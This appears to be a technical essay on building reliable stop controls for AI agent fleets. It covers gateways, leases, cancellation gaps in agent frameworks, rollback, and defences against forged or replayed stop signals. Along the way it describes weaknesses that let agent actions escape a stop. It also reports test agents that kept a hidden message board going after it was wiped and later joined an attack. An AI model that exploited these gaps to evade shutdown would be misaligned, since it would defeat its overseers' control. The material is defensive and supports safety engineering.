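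OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. The inference software has far fewer versions, and the company manages it more centrally (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A job with badly broken code is therefore as easy to stop as any other. Engines that aren't connected to Control Room would escape the check, so OpenAI continuously scans for any that somebody has started without it or with the connection switched off, according to Diario TI.

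If the monitor's order had gone straight to a working Control Room in September, the run could have ended by about 10:03 instead of 12:34, but if the order had depended on the same uncertain reviewers, the run would have ended at about the same time as it did. The 35 seconds starts when the order arrives, and OpenAI has not published how long an order takes to follow an alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI also has not released figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped jobs. All the performance claims come from OpenAI and cover only its research. OpenAI says it can already take down models on its customer-facing platform quickly, but does not give a time.

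Control Room stops a model from producing output but doesn't stop programs the model has already started, so the gateway should also have a similar check for agents that act on outside systems. That check would use each agent's credentials instead of the job ID.

### Leases

A lease stops an agent when the operator or a monitor withholds the next renewal, so nobody has to deliver a stop order. The cached approvals in Control Room work much the same way, since each lets a job continue for a short time and then lapses.

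Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and a monitor renews it every 10 seconds. When the monitor decides to stop an agent, the current lease has between 20 and 30 seconds left. The agent stops after 25 seconds on average and 30 at worst. In the worst case, it can take 20 + 2 × 30 = 80 actions before it stops.

The monitor sends each renewal when the lease has 20 seconds left. If a sudden delay holds renewals up for longer than that, every lease expires and all 50 agents stop, even if nothing is wrong with any of them. A delay that builds up slowly is less dangerous because the renewals, though late, still arrive little more than ten seconds apart. Each one then extends the lease before it expires, provided the lease runs from the time the gateway processes the renewal.

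In the example, renewals that share the queue with ordinary actions would still arrive with ten seconds to spare during the ten-second backlog. But the runaway script, which adds 400 actions a second to the backlog when its agent has no bucket, would create a 20-second queue in five seconds. Every renewal sent after that would arrive too late, so one faulty agent would halt the other 49. Buckets of 50 permits instead of 20 could also make renewals late without any agent exceeding its limit, because a joint burst would put 2,500 actions in the queue. The agents might then stop, wait for the queue to clear, get their leases back, burst again with full buckets and stop again.

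Renewals therefore need priority too, and there are more of them than stop signals. Fifty agents renewing every ten seconds send five renewals a second, which takes 5% of the gateway's time. If the agents' own limits already add up to the gateway's full capacity, the builder has to lower them to make room. Shortening the lease to three seconds, with a renewal every second, would stop an agent within three seconds, but the renewals would take half the gateway's time and could be no more than two seconds late. Stop signals should rank above renewals, so that a busy renewal service can't delay them. Because renewals arrive on a schedule, the gateway can also cap them tightly, at perhaps one per agent every five seconds.

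The agent's own software shouldn't renew the lease, because a runaway agent would keep renewing it for as long as it ran. The renewal should come from something else that has checked what the agent is doing, since a program stuck in a loop can still report that it is running. The gateway should measure the lease by its own clock, so that an agent on a machine with a slow clock doesn't get extra time.

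Much longer leases can instead limit how much an unattended agent spends. Suppose the agent that spent $10,800 over a weekend by resubmitting the same job had held an eight-hour permission that only a person could renew. With nobody in the office to renew it, the agent would have stopped after spending at most $1,440. Renewing dozens of leases every morning would cause approval fatigue, so this works best for a few agents whose owners have a reason to check them.

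### Cutting the rate to almost nothing

A builder who already has a rate limiter can use it to stop almost all traffic. Chainlink's CCIP, a service that moves digital assets between blockchains, limits transfers with token buckets that count the amount moved. Chainlink's *Emergency Actions (Incident Response Only)* tells operators who suspect trouble on one route to set both the bucket's capacity and its refill rate to 1, in both directions. The software does not accept zero while a limit is switched on, so a tiny transfer can still succeed. Other routes carry on as usual.

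How tight a minimal refill rate is depends on the asset's smallest unit, as Chainlink warns. A refill of one unit a second lets through 86,400 units a day, which is less than a tenth of a coin if the coin divides into a million units, but 86,400 coins if it doesn't divide at all. Most agents' actions are like the indivisible coin. An agent that deletes one email a second deletes 3,600 an hour, so a "minimal" rate for an agent has to be something like one action an hour, or zero where the software permits it, as AWS's does.

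The capacity has to come down along with the refill rate, because an agent whose bucket still holds 20 permits can take 20 more actions immediately, even if the refill rate drops to almost nothing. The order also has to reach the limiter. In CCIP, the new setting takes effect once the blockchain has confirmed the change, so an emergency setting may have to wait with other transactions when the blockchain is congested. Somebody also has to restore the old limits afterwards. Chainlink advises operators to recheck the units and existing settings first, which is easier if they wrote down the old values.

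A rate cut does little harm if the alarm is false, because the agent's work stays intact. In the September incident, people spent two and a half hours without settling whether to stop a run. They might have acted at once if the choice had been between letting the agent carry on and slowing it down. If a reviewer cuts an agent to two actions an hour, with a capacity of one, it can take six actions in that time instead of 18,020. A monitor could make that cut automatically at a level of suspicion too low to justify ending the run. A rate cut doesn't suit an agent whose next action could be a disaster on its own, such as deleting a database.

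### Combining the designs

No single design covers both a busy gateway and a broken one, so a sensible system uses at least two. For the 50 agents, the main mechanism could be a list of stopped agents that the gateway checks before each action. Orders to add agents to the list would arrive on an administrator's connection with reserved capacity, and one order could stop the whole fleet. The out-of-band route would be a cloud account that can shut down the agents' machines, which an operator would need if an agent got around the gateway or the list stopped working. Leases are worth adding where agents run unattended for long periods, because the other two mechanisms need a person or monitor to act.

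Whether the gateway should fail closed depends on what happens when an agent does nothing. An agent that sorts email can wait an hour without much harm. An agent that repairs servers is most needed during an outage, and a rule that stops every agent then would also stop the repairs. A builder could give such an agent a list of actions that remain available when its lease lapses, such as reading logs and undoing its own last change, and store the list in the gateway's own memory so that it does not depend on the failed system. The list has to be short because nobody can revoke it until the control system is back.

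## Making queued and running actions obey a stop

Even when a stop signal reaches the gateway immediately, an agent's actions may continue to take effect for minutes. Some are already in the queue, and others are waiting for a retry or running in parallel, like the programs that keep running after a Control Room stop. Some have passed to another service, which doesn't check the gateway's list of stopped agents.

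### Why actions outlast a stop

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's action can go ahead after the agent has been shut down. An agent makes a reservation with another service and leaves a message in that service's queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credentials and sees its program exit. But the service has already accepted the message, so it can still turn the reservation into a purchase, for example. The reply to the cancellation shows only that the request arrived, the exit shows only that one program ended, and the revocation doesn't affect work the service has already accepted.

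The protocols that connect agents to tools guarantee little more. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool should stop work when it receives a cancellation, but it may ignore it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviews the stop controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols. A2A, which agents use to give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel, and OpenAI's Agents SDK does not stop synchronous tools, which make the program wait until they finish.

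When a request times out under the Model Context Protocol, the sender should cancel it and stop waiting. The sender then doesn't know whether the action happened.

A cancelled job often stops only if its code checks for cancellation. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test in which a twelve-stage job was cancelled after its third write. Each stage waited 200 milliseconds and then made a write. When the code checked for cancellation before each write, it made no more writes. Without the check, it made all nine remaining writes, eight or nine of them after the system had answered the cancel request. If each stage had taken ten minutes, the job without the check would have kept writing for about an hour and a half.

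Clearing the queue removes only actions that agents have already requested. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when one agent produces faulty data and other agents act on it. Of 76 harmful actions that a stop could still have prevented, the agents had requested only one when the alert came. In a smart-home test, a planning agent gave an assistant a corrupted schedule. Blocking the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant began work still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Stopping the assistant as well prevented all 13, but the assistant then answered no questions.

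Airlock, the team's own system, records which agents have read which data, so it can pause only the affected agents or withdraw only the relevant permission. It blocked all 13 lamp commands without disturbing an unrelated agent that controlled other devices. But it relies on up-to-date records. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records arrived tens of seconds late, and harmful actions got through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. A builder without such records should stop every agent that could have read the faulty data.

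### One payment from decision to settlement

Suppose an agent decides to pay a $400 invoice by card. Card payments often have two steps. Authorisation reserves the money, and capture collects it.

| Stage | What a stop can still do |
|---|---|
| The model requests the payment | The agent's software or the gateway can refuse it |
| The payment waits in the gateway's queue | The gateway can discard it |
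| The gateway sends the payment to the provider | Nothing certain until the gateway learns whether it arrived |
| The provider authorises the payment | The gateway can withhold the capture and ask the provider to release the money |
| The provider captures the payment | The provider may be able to cancel it before settlement |
| The payment settles and the supplier has the money | Only a refund is possible, and the supplier may have to agree to it |

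Up to the second stage, a stop leaves nothing to clean up. After authorisation, a stop can still prevent payment to the supplier, but the $400 stays reserved until the provider releases it or the reservation expires. If the gateway refused every request after a stop, it would also refuse the request to release the money, so it needs a separate set of permissions for cleanup that the agent can't use.

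If the connection breaks during the third stage, the gateway should look up the payment instead of sending it again. Many providers accept an idempotency key, an identifier that stops them from carrying out the same request twice. The key makes an ordinary retry safe, but if the first attempt failed, a retry after a stop would still make the payment. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a business must check whether each payment is pending, is completed or can still be stopped, and should do so before it restarts the agent.

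### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Agent frameworks have their own stop controls, such as approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether operators can rely on them. The paper, from July 2026, is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also built the remedy it recommends. It tests four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
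2. An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an action.
4. Once the caller sees that a run has stopped or timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

The frameworks do not formally guarantee any of this. Khan infers the guarantees from the controls' names and the documentation, and an operator who clicks "reject" would probably infer the same.

The tests used ordinary code instead of a model to make the same requests every time, so chance did not affect the results. Each tool wrote one line to a log at the point where a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. Khan defined each failure in advance, then paused, rejected, resumed, cancelled or timed out a run and checked when and how often the line appeared.

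| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
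| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout late |

The approval failure occurs when an agent runs two branches of work in parallel. Pausing one branch for approval does not stop an action on the other branch in the same step, and that action finishes too soon for a rejection to prevent it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that were in the same step as an approval but on another branch took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

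When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so an email sent just before the pause is sent again. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

After a cancellation, the Python frameworks stop waiting for a tool that runs on a separate thread, but the thread keeps running. Three of them did stop tools written to be interruptible. In JavaScript, even tools written to be interruptible ran to completion. Timeouts varied most. OpenAI's kit doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least warns the builder. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had taken effect. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

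Public bug reports support some of these findings. Khan found 13 reports from other developers. Six were about repeated actions, two were about runs that continued after cancellation, and five were about approvals in parallel branches. None of those five described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding.

### Results with live models

To see whether real models would trigger the approval failure, Khan gave four models three tasks and ran each task 100 times per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a risky action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

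This 18% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the three tasks tend to make models request a risky action and a harmless lookup together. Across a broader set of ten tasks, GPT-4o made such joint requests 14% of the time and Claude 4%. Whenever a model made a joint request, the test ran it in a LangGraph workflow with the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. The action took effect in all 215 cases, as expected from the earlier tests. If the approval had come before the risky action on the same branch, the action would presumably have waited, like the 363 in the random workflows.

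Results differed on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 turns where GPT-4o or Claude requested a risky action, neither model combined it with a lookup. GPT-4o accounted for 52 of those turns and requested two or more changes at once in 9 of them. This is more dangerous than combining a change with a lookup, because one change may go ahead while a person is deciding whether to approve the other. When Khan wrote tasks that called for two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs.

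GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently, so a builder shouldn't depend on a model's tendency to do one thing at a time. The simplest precautions are to require separate approval for each risky action and to run them one after another.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before it takes effect. Each request to the gate carries the run's name and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released that action. Otherwise it holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate refuses its next action. With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs.

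In 20 τ-bench conversations lasting 30 to 40 seconds each, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. Saving every decision to disk, so that a crash does not erase it, raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. The gateway in the running example takes 10 milliseconds per action, so waiting for each decision in turn would roughly halve its capacity. It should request several decisions at once, since SoundGate saved about 12,000 decisions a second with 128 clients.

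All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. Connecting a tool takes 22 lines of Python, but any tool left unconnected by mistake can act freely. Khan therefore also used Linux network controls that let a tool's process contact only the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Because these tools can't reach outside services, the gate has to send approved actions for them. Tools that act through shared files need separate restrictions.

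A stop can also arrive after the gate has released an action but before the tool carries it out, and SoundGate cannot recall the action. Airlock narrows this gap by checking permission again at the last moment, under a lock that stop orders must also take. Each stop order therefore comes either before the action, and blocks it, or after Airlock has recorded the action. If a tool crashes after SoundGate releases an action but before carrying it out, SoundGate will refuse the retry as a duplicate, so somebody has to notice that the action never happened.

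### A stop procedure

The order of the steps matters, because an agent that can still act will refill a queue while the operator clears it.

1. **Refuse new actions.** The gateway refuses requests from the agent, its sub-agents, its retries and any jobs it has scheduled. Services that hold its earlier requests should refuse them too. In a small set of tests by Zhu and Wang, withdrawing an agent's authority did not stop an action already on a schedule, but also blocking it at the service did.
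2. **Discard the backlog.** The gateway removes the stopped agent's queued actions and keeps a record of them. It should check the list of stopped agents when an action reaches the front of the queue, since a check made when the action joined may be out of date. In the 50-agent burst, this removes the faulty agent's 20 actions and leaves the other 980.
3. **Cancel what can be cancelled.** The gateway asks every tool and outside service to cancel work in progress, and then checks what happened.
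4. **List what cannot be cancelled.** The list should separate actions that have finished, actions still running and actions whose state nobody knows. Zhu and Wang insist on that last category, so that no system reports a complete stop merely because a service failed to answer.
5. **Undo what can be undone.** This should wait until running actions have finished, or a late write could reverse the repair.

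The first step has to cover agents that haven't started yet. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents in its cybersecurity tests were using a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues recount that after the experiments were stopped and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

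A cap on simultaneous work keeps the list in the fourth step short. If each of 50 agents may have five jobs open with outside services, a stop could leave 250 jobs to check. At two minutes each, checking them would take one person more than eight hours.

### Undoing completed steps

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly: the earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it. Of 203 tools in the paper's catalogue that do more than read, 115 are rated in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One author reviewed a sample of 148 with help from AI and agreed with only 75. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer considered the tool harder to undo than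 its draft rating indicated.

Restoring an old version can also destroy someone else's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased a later edit by another writer. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Before undoing anything, the gateway should therefore check whether the file or record has changed since the agent edited it.

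*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare to undo their actions. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent. Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened an account and then charged it, the refund has to come before the account closes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still.

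Restoring a saved copy of the agent does not undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own knowledge from the changes it has made in the world. Restoring a copy resets only the knowledge. Emails sent after the copy was saved stay sent, but the agent no longer has any record of them and may send them again if it resumes from that point. The system should use the gateway's log, which the restore does not affect, to determine what remains to be done.

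### When to finish a step before stopping

Stopping an action immediately can do more damage than stopping it after a short delay. Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records from an old database table to a new one, and deletes each record from the old table after copying it. If it stops halfway, each table holds half the customers, and a website that reads only one table can't find the rest. Restoring a backup would bring them back but would erase any orders placed since the migration began.

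A database transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the whole migration is one transaction, an immediate halt is safe because the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction that large could block other users, so engineers often work in batches. If a batch moves 10,000 records in two seconds, the migration takes about 33 minutes, but the gateway can stop it between batches within two seconds. Stopping partway leaves the records split between two tables, so the website must be able to read both until somebody completes or reverses the migration.

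If the gateway allows a step to finish after a stop, it should finish only that step, using fixed code that gives the model no further choices. It should also halt the step after a time limit, because a step that hangs would otherwise delay the stop indefinitely.

If the step itself is causing the harm, for example by deleting the wrong table, it is better to halt immediately. The person who presses the stop button won't have time to decide this, so the builder should choose the response to a stop for each kind of action in advance. The agent should have no say in the choice, or it could avoid a stop by labelling every action as a migration.

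| Action in progress | Response to a stop |
|---|---|
| Searching files | Halt immediately |
| Emailing 500 people | Halt before the next email |
| Paying by card, after authorisation | Withhold the capture and release the money |
| Moving a batch of records | Finish the batch, but halt after ten seconds |
| Deleting backups | Halt immediately, even if some are already gone |

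## Guarding against forged stop signals and false claims to priority

If a gateway obeys every stop order immediately, an outsider who can forge one can halt useful work, sometimes for profit. A fraudster, for example, might want to stop the agent that screens payments for fraud. Agents and their users can also abuse a fast channel by labelling ordinary requests as urgent to avoid the limits.

An exemption from rate limits makes forged stop signals and false claims to priority more rewarding. A forged stop order that is exempt takes effect within about 10 milliseconds instead of waiting in the queue and using up a permit, and the forger can send any number of them. In the 50-agent example, each agent is limited to 2 actions a second. If the gateway exempted anything marked "urgent", one agent could use that label to take all 100 actions a second that the gateway can handle. The other 49 would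 get nothing, and genuine stop signals would have to compete with that agent's traffic.

Honest users and models can make false claims to priority. A user with a deadline sincerely thinks the job is urgent, and a model that reads "this is urgent" in its instructions may set the priority label itself. If nothing limits use of the label, most traffic will end up in the top class, where priority no longer shortens anyone's wait.

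### Forged stop signals on railways

Polish trains brake automatically when they receive an emergency radio signal called radio-stop. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish rail magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*, traces the system to a collision near Otłoczyn in 1980 that killed 67 people. The dispatchers knew two trains were heading towards each other but had no way to stop them.

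The emergency stop signal used on Polish railways carries no proof of who sent it. On the night of 25 August 2023, forged signals delayed more than 20 train services in north-western Poland, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. Police arrested two men that Sunday, one of them a police officer, but the signals continued and had stopped another 25 trains in four regions by 1 pm on Tuesday.

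A deputy minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, while the security website Niebezpiecznik thought pranks were more likely. The rail regulator had already recorded between 482 and 709 unauthorised signals a year from 2018 to 2022, and reported that thieves had used some to stop freight trains and steal fuel or gravel. ABW, Poland's internal security agency, later announced the arrest of a man caught trying to stop another train, after a series of incidents in Lower Silesia that began in March 2024.

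Each false stop does little damage. Ireneusz Merchel, the president of the railway operator, said that one delays passenger trains by tens of seconds to a dozen or so minutes. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* also reports his estimate that replacing the radios would cost about 200 million zloty. If new radios prevented every false signal for ten years, at the recent average of 565 a year, they would cost about 35,000 zloty per signal prevented.

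The repair has also been slow. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament in January that the railway could not switch off the old signal until a digital radio system was running. The railway had equipped about 1,600 kilometres of line with digital radio, and the current project covered 13,800. The ministry could not give a completion date. Meanwhile, the operator planned to start studying a version of the old signal that would be harder to imitate.

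American freight trains have a similar weakness. The locomotive can send brake commands by radio to a device on the last car. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker could send false commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw (CVE-2025-1727) affects every version of the protocol. Each message includes a checksum, a number calculated from its contents to reveal transmission errors. But anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a false message, so it doesn't identify the sender.

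CISA says nobody can exploit the flaw remotely, and as of September 2025 it knew of no public attacks. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, plans no software fix because the problem is in the protocol. The railroads' trade association is working on replacement equipment. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025), the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

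A forged Polish signal can only stop trains, so it mostly causes delays, but a forged American command might leave a train unable to stop. This difference is another reason to keep orders to resume an agent, or to raise its limit, off the stop channel. Builders should also add authentication before launch, when it is a small programming job. Adding it later can mean replacing equipment that many companies already use, as both railways have to do.

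### Stopping an agent through what it reads

An attacker who can't reach the stop channel may still be able to stop an agent through its input. Emails, web pages and tool results all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell its owner's orders from text in a document that imitates them. Planted text can also stall the agent until it reaches one of its own limits and is cut off, as happened in the customer-service tests by Chen and colleagues. They designed their attacks to waste tokens, so the results don't show how often a model would obey a planted order to quit.

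Authentication can't prevent a stop when planted text stalls an agent, because the order comes from a genuine budget or circuit breaker. But the builder can make the stop less disruptive. If outsiders can influence the measurement that trips a breaker, the breaker should pause the agent and save its work rather than terminate it. The alert should include the last few inputs so that a person can remove the planted text before the agent resumes. Otherwise the agent will read it again and stall.

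Software should check who sent a command typed into a chat. OpenClaw, for example, aborts a run at the single word "stop". In a group chat, anybody could halt an agent with this rule unless the software first checked that the message came from the owner. The software should make this check before the model sees the message, and should never look for commands in emails, web pages or tool results.

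### Signatures and replay

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The operator's phone or the monitor signs each stop order with its secret key. The gateway checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The check typically takes well under a millisecond, while an action in the example takes 10 milliseconds. A simpler scheme gives both sides the same secret, but then anyone who steals the gateway's copy can forge orders.

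A signature doesn't show that an order is new. Someone could record a genuine stop order and send it again a week later, after the agent has restarted, and the signature would still be valid. Engineers call this a replay attack. The usual defence is to put the time and a unique number in each order. The gateway rejects any order that is too old or whose number it has already seen. A gateway that accepts orders up to ten minutes old and receives five a second has to store 3,000 numbers. A one-minute limit would need less memory, but the gateway would reject genuine orders from a phone whose clock was two minutes slow.

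Operators can also guard against replayed stop orders without relying on clocks. If every run has its own ID, as jobs do in OpenAI's Control Room, and each order names the run it applies to, replaying an old order has no effect because that run has already stopped. An order to stop the whole fleet can include a generation number, which increases by one each time the fleet restarts. The operator's emergency tool needs the current number, so it should save the latest one every time it connects.

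Replaying an order to resume is more dangerous, because it could restart an agent that somebody has just stopped. Each resume order should therefore name the stop it reverses, and the gateway should accept it only once. Lease renewals need the same protection, or an attacker could keep a runaway agent going by resending an old renewal.

Signatures don't help if an attacker blocks a stop order before it reaches the gateway. Leases cover that case, because an agent also stops when no renewal arrives.

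### Who assigns priority

The gateway should assign each request's priority class based on the sender's verified identity and what the request would do, both of which it can check itself, and ignore any label the sender adds. Google's services label their own requests, but they run code written by the company's engineers. An agent decides what to send while it is running, and may have just read a stranger's text.

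Users sometimes know a request is urgent for reasons the gateway can't detect, such as a customer waiting on the phone. The builder can let each user mark a small number of requests as urgent, perhaps ten a day. A user who uses these up on routine work has none left for an emergency. Urgent requests should still count against the agent's rate limit, so that they move up the queue without letting the agent send more requests overall.

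The stop class can be stricter. If its messages can contain only the stop order, the run's ID, a unique number and a signature, an agent cannot use them to send an email or make a payment. Kubernetes' exemption for administrators is much broader, because it also covers requests unrelated to stopping anything.

### Who may stop which agents

Suppose ten monitors each watch five of the 50 agents. A thief who steals one monitor's key can halt all 50 agents if every key works on every agent, but only five if each key works only on the agents its monitor watches.

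A stop key should only let its holder stop agents. An operator can then keep stop keys on several phones, because a thief who steals one can interrupt work but can't read data or make payments. Each phone should have a separate key, so the operator can cancel a stolen one without disabling the rest. Agents should be able to stop themselves and any sub-agents they started, but they rarely need to stop anything else. An agent should never have the right to stop its own monitor.

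An order to stop the whole fleet could require approval from two people, but two people have to be available. If each person answers within a minute nine times in ten, and their absences are independent, both people in a pair will answer 81% of the time. With five people on the list, at least two will answer 99.95% of the time. Absences tend to coincide at night and on holidays, so the real figures would be lower. A compromise is to let one person pause the fleet for ten minutes while they look for a second person to confirm the order.

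### Stronger checks for restarting

Trains on the Polish railways stop when they receive a stop signal, before anyone checks whether it is genuine. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Merchel explains that the dispatcher and the driver then contact each other at once to check. If the signal was false, the trains move on within minutes.

The same sequence suits agents, because a check before the stop gives a runaway agent more time to act, while a check before the restart only prolongs a pause. The person who approves a restart should know why the agent stopped and whether anyone has fixed the cause. Someone has to be on duty to approve restarts. If approvals wait for office hours, one forged stop signal at 6 pm halts work for 15 hours, which gives attackers more reason to forge one.

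### When a check blocks a genuine stop

Suppose an operator has to sign in through the company's identity service before sending a stop order, and the service is down. If the sign-in attempt takes 30 seconds to fail, each agent can take 80 actions in that time. The service may well be down because of the same problem the operator is trying to stop, such as runaway agents flooding it with sign-in requests. Its average availability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work in an emergency.

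Signatures avoid this dependence if the gateway stores the public keys and checks orders itself. It still has to find out which keys have been stolen, usually from a list that another service publishes. If it can't fetch the latest list, it should check stop orders against its last copy and refuse all orders to resume. The gateway should also obey a stop order signed with a recently expired key and alert somebody, since the sender probably forgot to renew the key.

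The gateway must also treat a stop order that fails verification differently from one it cannot verify. Suppose it pauses an agent as soon as an order arrives, checks the sender with the identity service, and resumes the agent unless the service confirms the order. An outage of that service would then reverse every genuine stop received during it. If the service doesn't respond, the agent should stay paused until a person decides what to do.

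### Weighing false stops against missed ones

Some orders will arrive that nobody can verify in time. Let q be the share of unverified stop orders that are forged, M the cost of ignoring a genuine order, and F the cost of obeying a forged one. Obeying an order costs q × F on average, and ignoring it costs (1 − q) × M. The gateway should therefore obey if

(1 − q) × M > q × F

which is the same as q < M/(M + F).

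| Cost of a missed stop, relative to a false one | Obey if the forged share is below | Forged orders per genuine one at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 10 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

If missing a genuine stop order does 100 times as much harm as obeying a forged one, it makes sense to obey unverified stop orders even when 98 in 100 are forged. The opposite applies to unverified orders to resume. Obeying a forged one restarts an agent that should stay stopped, which does as much harm as missing a genuine stop order. Refusing a genuine one only prolongs the pause, which does as much harm as obeying a forged stop order. The gateway should therefore obey unverified orders to resume only if fewer than about 1% are forged.

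Poland's figures allow a rough check of its policy of stopping for every signal. In 2021, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd*, accident investigators counted 706 signals and could not identify the sender of 460 (65%), some of which may have been genuine. An earlier government audit credited the system with preventing 58 accidents between 2012 and mid-2017, when the railway recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals. If those 58 were the only genuine signals, then q, the share of signals that were false, was 97%, and obeying every signal was worthwhile if preventing one accident justified 32 false stops. Even if every false signal delayed ten trains by 15 minutes, the total would be about 80 hours of train delay per accident prevented, which is worthwhile if even a few of those accidents would have been serious.

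The calculation treats q as fixed, but an attacker can raise it by sending more forgeries. Suppose a false stop costs $50, a missed one costs $5,000, and one genuine unverified order arrives each month. If 99 forged orders also arrive, obeying every order costs $4,950, slightly less than missing the genuine one. With 101 forgeries, obeying costs $5,050, so the rule is to ignore every unverified order, and the attacker has disabled the stop signal. An attacker who controlled one of the agents could send false alarms until the operator began ignoring them, then use the agent to do harm. No threshold can prevent this, because forged messages cost almost nothing to send.

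Refusing every unverified order removes the attacker's influence but also blocks some genuine orders. If it blocks a fraction d of them, the harm per genuine order is d × M, where M is the harm from missing one. Obeying everything instead causes harm of n × F, where n is the number of forged orders for each genuine one and F is the harm from obeying a forgery. Refusal is therefore less harmful when n exceeds d × M/F. If M is 100 times F and the checks wrongly reject one genuine order in 100, refusal is less harmful once forged orders outnumber genuine ones. If they wrongly reject one in ten, it is less harmful only when there are more than ten forgeries for each genuine order. More reliable checks therefore make it reasonable to refuse unverified orders even when forgeries are less common.

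A short pause is often better than either obeying fully or refusing. If an agent responds to an unverified order by pausing for five minutes instead of losing an hour's work, a false stop costs about $4 instead of $50, and the threshold rises from 99% to 99.9%. But a forged order every five minutes would keep the agent paused all day. The gateway could allow each agent one unverified pause an hour, which would limit the loss to a twelfth of the agent's time. If a forged order used up that pause, though, the gateway would ignore a genuine unverified order for the rest of the hour.

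| Result of the check | Order to stop | Order to resume |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid and the sender has the right to give the order | Stop the agent | Resume once a person has reviewed the cause |
| The signature is valid, but the key has expired or the list of stolen keys is out of date | Stop the agent and alert somebody | Refuse |
| The gateway cannot complete the check | Pause until a person decides | Refuse |
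| The signature is missing or wrong | Pause for five minutes, at most once an hour | Refuse |

The five-minute pause makes sense only where few people can reach the stop channel. An emergency button on a factory wall needs no password because only people in the building can press it, and a channel on a private network has some of this protection. If the gateway accepts messages from the open internet, nearly all unsigned orders will be forged, so the gateway should refuse them and give operators a second way to send signed orders.

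## Handling bursts of priority traffic

Signatures keep out forged orders, but enough valid stop orders can still overload a gateway. Suppose that ten of the 50 agents go wrong and three monitors detect it. Each monitor sends a stop order for each of the ten agents and repeats it five times a second until the agent stops sending requests. The agents' programs keep retrying the requests that the gateway refuses, so the monitors keep sending orders, 150 a second in total.

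The gateway takes 10 milliseconds to carry out each stop signal, so it can handle 100 a second. If stop signals have strict priority, they take up all of its time, and the 40 healthy agents get nothing done. The backlog of stop signals grows by 50 a second. After a minute it holds 3,000, and a signal to stop an eleventh agent has to wait 30 seconds. That agent's new actions are also blocked, because they have lower priority than the stop signals, but any jobs it has already passed to other services continue until the gateway cancels them.

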